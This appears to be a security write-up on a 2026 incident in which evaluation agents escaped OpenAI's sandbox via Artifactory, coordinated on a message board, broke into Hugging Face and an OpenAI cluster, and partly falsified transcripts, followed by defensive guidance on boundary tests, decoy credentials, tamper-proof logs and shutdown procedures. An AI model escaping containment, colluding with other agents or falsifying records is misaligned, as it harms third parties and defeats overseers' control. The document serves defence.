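
The host failed too. On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. One then tried to contact the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt, as they should when a host is compromised, but the agent got out through Artifactory. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to take over a machine that ran Artifactory.

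The difficulty of the tasks gave the agents a reason to keep looking. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks were ones that none of its models had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join in. Operators of a private cluster can reduce this pressure with little effort by giving every job a time limit and letting the agent report that the job is impossible.

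### What happened at Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents believed that Hugging Face might hold solutions or clues about how the test scored them.

On 11 July, the agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, which ran their code when it processed the file. They eventually ran code on 41 production workers, the machines that process datasets. They took full control of at least one production node, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI says the episode didn't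 affect its customers' data.

Hugging Face later reconstructed 17,613 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 of them on 11 July, or about one every 11 seconds. The speed was more remarkable than the weaknesses, and Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

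### The timeline as a test of detection

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note in Artifactory | No reported response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue |
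| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Found the break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Resumed the evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new board | No reported response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported response |
| 19 July | Took over a research cluster at OpenAI | Received an alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping runs at 17:37 |
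| 20 July | | Blocked the evaluation completely and told Hugging Face of the link |

The responders on 27 June connected the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach other machines. They still advised that the run didn't need to stop, and the agents kept going for another 22 days. The alert had reached the right people, but OpenAI had no rule that agents that cross a boundary must be stopped even if they have done no visible damage.

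The restart on 7 July shows that a repair can pass a test and still leave a way out. On 6 July, after the rebuild, three attempts to reach outside addresses through Artifactory returned errors, so a test that repeated those requests would have passed. About 35 hours later, an agent reached a public website by another route.

On 19 July, most of the damage came after the alert. In the five and a half hours before responders began stopping the runs, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store, took over the host and created an administrator account. Responders deleted that account eight hours after the agents created it. They also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to send messages.

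Hugging Face had a similar gap between detecting an attack and responding to it. Its detection system, which uses language models to sort security signals, linked the signs of the attack. But techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system didn't alert the on-call team. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day.

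### How far OpenAI's changes would help

OpenAI now requires untrusted model code to run in a virtual machine. In July, two agents took over the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's plan allows for this by assuming that any workload, service or node may be compromised.

The network now has two independent layers of control, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster, and OpenAI is adding measures to stop workloads from changing their own network limits. These changes address a failure on 19 July, when agents used stolen cloud credentials to create load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers, and potentially exposed some internal systems to the internet. However, a second layer would have done little to stop the 8 July escape if it had also allowed Artifactory's outgoing connections.

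Removing Artifactory from the research environment closes that path and is the change most relevant to this incident. Some high-risk workloads may still use a service that holds cached internet content, and others may get permission to fetch live pages through it. An earlier version of this arrangement also failed on 26 May, when agents with access to OpenAI's web cache used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, then built a relay there for further requests. The replacement therefore needs tests for writing as well as reading, including requests to sites on its approved list.

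OpenAI is also continuously using its own models to attack its research environments. This should find gaps that a fixed checklist misses, and it repeats the search as the systems change. It can't show that no gaps remain, since a stronger model may later find one.

Faster shutdown may matter most. Monitors that read models' reasoning now page staff about severe cases, and staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule had covered the alert of 19 July, staff would have paused the runs by about 12:35, two hours before agents read the secrets. It might not have helped on 27 June, when the responders knew the alert was real and judged it harmless. For such cases, OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that always require escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

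OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That probably overstates how much warning they would give in future incidents, because OpenAI improved them using what it learned from this one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models, for example by rewarding them for stopping safely when a task is broken.

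### Anthropic's tests with an open internet connection

Anthropic had a simpler failure involving misconfigured test environments that were connected to the internet. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that their instructions described as simulations. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

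Anthropic's models had no working boundary to get through, and trying to reach an outside server before each run should have exposed that mistake in seconds. OpenAI's boundary would have passed the same test because it blocked direct connections as intended, but the agents found another way through. An operator therefore needs both a quick check that the known limits are on and a search for routes that nobody has listed. Telling a model that it is in a simulation is not a substitute for either, and it may make the model less careful if the statement is false.

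### Tests that must fail

The example cluster can run the quick check with a set of forbidden actions. A trusted program starts a test worker with the same image, network policy and kind of credential as a real worker, then has it attempt each action.

| Forbidden action | What counts as a pass | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contact an outside server directly, through DNS and with `ping` | The server receives nothing | A route that the test doesn't try |
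| Contact another worker or a GPU server | The target receives nothing | A path through a service that both can reach |
| Ask the mirror for an unknown package | The mirror refuses and sends no request of its own | A flaw that lets a worker take over the mirror |
| Read a random marker that another test session has saved | The marker appears in no file, cache or model answer | Mix-ups that occur only under heavy load, and leaks through timing |
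| Leave a note where another session can find it | The second session finds no trace | Data hidden in places the second session doesn't search |
| Use the credential of a session that has ended | Every service refuses it | A new credential that someone made with a stolen signing key |
| Keep running after the controller orders a stop | The process and its connections end within the time limit | Programs that the worker started on other machines |

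The outside server in the first row belongs to the operator and records whatever arrives. Its record is stronger evidence than an error message inside the worker, because a firewall may let a request and its data out and block only the reply. The trusted program should take its results from the receiving machines and the firewall, since a faulty or compromised worker could report false ones.

A test can also pass because it is broken. If the test worker has no network connection, every forbidden connection fails and the test passes without checking the boundary. The test therefore needs to pair each forbidden action with a permitted one that must succeed, such as downloading an approved package or using a current credential.

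A connection test passes if either the host's firewall or the network firewall blocks the connection, so a pass doesn't show that both work. To test the network firewall alone, the operator can take one CPU host out of service, switch off its firewall and repeat the connection tests. To test the host's firewall, the operator can run the tests with it on and check whether any of the traffic reached the network firewall. If any did, the host's firewall has failed.

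The tests should run on every host. If one of the ten has an old configuration, testing a single random host finds the fault 10% of the time. The tests should also run after every change to an image, firewall rule, credential service or supporting service. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from several small changes that seem unrelated, so the tests should run on a schedule too. With 1,200 sessions in an eight-hour working day, a fault that appears just after a daily test could affect all 1,200 before the next one. Hourly tests would limit that to about 150.

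To look for unlisted routes, the operator can give a capable model a copy of the cluster and ask it to place a marker on the outside server. The copy should contain no real data, and its credentials shouldn't work anywhere else. It also needs a separate outer firewall that lets traffic reach only the operator's server. Someone who didn't build the copy should run the quick tests before the model starts, or the exercise could repeat Anthropic's mistake. Several instances should work together for hours, because OpenAI's agents combined one another's discoveries, and a single agent with a short limit could miss what a group would find. Even a long, unsuccessful search shows only that this model didn't find a route in the time it had.

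### Decoy credentials

A *decoy credential* looks useful but gives no access, and no legitimate job needs it. If somebody uses it, the service that receives it raises an alarm. SANS, a security training organisation, also recommends fake identities, package registries and clusters. It points out that the early probing in the July attack produced only signals that were each too weak for staff to escalate. An attempt to use a decoy is much stronger evidence.

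The agents' behaviour suggests that decoy credentials would have worked. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access before sharing the credentials with the other agents. An intruder that tests every credential it finds will soon try a decoy. If it finds one real credential and three decoys and tries them in random order, it has a 75% chance of trying a decoy first.

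In the example cluster, the controller can put a different decoy in each session's environment, such as a fake key for the code server or the job queue, so that an alarm identifies the session. The alarm should sound only when someone uses the key, because an honest agent may read the file containing it while looking for a setting. Some false alarms will remain, since an overzealous model may try a key simply because it is there, but the controller should stop those sessions too.

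Decoys don't catch a worker that misuses only what it already has. The message board at OpenAI began with a credential that the agents were allowed to use, so no decoy would have revealed the board. Agents that share information can warn each other once one has set off an alarm, which is a reason to replace decoys regularly and vary how they look.

### Logs that workers can't change

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, all on a small scale. The agents had found a way to run one command while the record showed another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that reached its graders and monitors. These findings are hard to compare without more detail, but an operator can prepare for either possibility by recording a command's effects as well as its text.

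For the example cluster, that means three records from different places. The controller logs each command it sends. The host logs which programs start and which files they open. The network firewall logs each connection, with its destination and size. If the controller logged a test run but the firewall logged an attempt to reach a GPU server, somebody should investigate.

All three go to a separate log server that accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be edited or deleted. Its administrators should use credentials that the rest of the cluster doesn't hold. The secrets that agents read at OpenAI on 19 July included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The code workers never contact the log server directly, so they can't use it as another message board.

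An intruder who takes over a host can falsify that host's later log entries, but can't change the earlier ones or the firewall's. The intruder could also stop the host's logging, so the server should raise an alarm if a host goes silent for more than a minute or so. A person or model also has to read the logs and see related events together, because a blocked connection that may mean nothing alone probably matters if it is one of 50 from the same session.

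### When to stop workers automatically

At the 11 July rate, the agents would take about 160 actions during a 30-minute wait for a person's decision. The controller should therefore act on the clearest signals immediately and consult a person afterwards.

| Signal | Automatic action |
|---|---|
| Someone uses a decoy credential | Pause the session and cut its network access |
| The network firewall blocks traffic that the host's firewall should have stopped | Cut off the host, which interrupts 20 sessions |
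| A forbidden test action succeeds | Stop starting sessions on the affected hosts and close the route |
| The mirror gains an administrator or tries to contact the internet | Cut off the mirror and pause all code workers |
| Nobody has explained a serious alert within 30 minutes | Pause every session it concerns |

The second signal deserves more attention than operators usually give to blocked traffic, because a log entry saying "blocked" can look like good news. When the agent with control of its virtual machine tried to reach the internet on 9 July, the refusal was a sign that the sandbox had already failed.

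How much work an alarm stops should depend on how reliable the signal is. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one session in 1,000. If it pauses only that session, the cluster loses about one session a day. If it pauses the whole cluster, it interrupts up to 200 sessions a day, and staff will soon turn the monitor off. An intruder could also trigger alarms deliberately to stop other people's work, so a signal that one session can trigger should normally stop only that session or its host.

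The shutdown must also work when an intruder controls a host and ignores the controller's order to pause its workers. The network firewall should then drop the host's traffic, and an administrator can switch off its power through the management network if necessary. In a stricter arrangement, the firewall admits each host's traffic only while a small, separate program renews the host's permission every minute. If monitoring fails, the permissions lapse and the firewall blocks traffic automatically. This arrangement makes the cluster less reliable, because a fault in the program also stops legitimate work, so it best suits the highest-risk jobs.

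To stop every worker, an operator has to know which ones are running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family, then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. The operator of the example cluster should regularly compare the controller's list of workers with what is running on the hosts and GPUs. A shutdown drill every few months, timed from the first alert to the last closed connection, would reveal workers missing from the list and staff who don't know they have the authority to stop workers.

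### The order of a response

*Responders should cut the network first*, because every other step takes time and an intruder with a connection can keep moving data. If staff revoke credentials first, the intruder may notice and use whatever still works to obtain new ones. Responders should make the cut at the network firewall and leave only the management network open. Cutting the network doesn't stop anything that has already left. The agents controlled their Hugging Face workers partly from another customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Responders should therefore search the firewall's log for outside destinations and contact their owners. OpenAI and Hugging Face established their connection on 20 July by comparing stolen credentials that each had found.

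*The next step is to revoke credentials*, including all those listed in the permission table as readable by the compromised component. Signing keys matter most, because anyone who has one can create valid credentials after staff have cancelled the old ones. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache and used it to become administrators again. Replacing a signing key may end every session that depends on it, but revoking other credentials won't keep out an attacker who still has a working key.

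The cluster destroys code workers after each session and rebuilds hosts every day, which would erase evidence that investigators need. The controller has to suspend both routines for the affected machines and pause workers instead of deleting them. If each of a host's 20 workers has 4 GB of memory, copying it all takes 80 seconds at 1 GB a second. The copies will contain users' files and perhaps working credentials, so they need the same protection as the originals.

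Staff also need tools that can process attack logs. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands in it. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. The example cluster already has models, but responders should run one on a clean machine and test it on an old attack log before an incident. They should also check its conclusions, since the log may contain false evidence or instructions aimed at the model reading it.

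Operators should *rebuild last*, from images that the compromised machines couldn't change, and try the forbidden actions again before any user's work returns. On 5 July, OpenAI did much of this correctly. It took Artifactory offline, kept a copy of its storage, revoked credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. But the rebuilt service could still contact the internet, and agents could still write to it. The research model had also trained while the earlier message board and internet access existed. OpenAI thinks this training may have reinforced the model's habit of looking for such routes, which rebuilding the server wouldn't change.

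Before reopening the cluster, the operator should identify the permission that allowed the intrusion and either remove it or justify keeping it. If the model caused the trouble, the operator should replace it or give it fewer tools. One team's sessions can then return on a single host. The other teams should follow only after the tests have passed on that host under real load.
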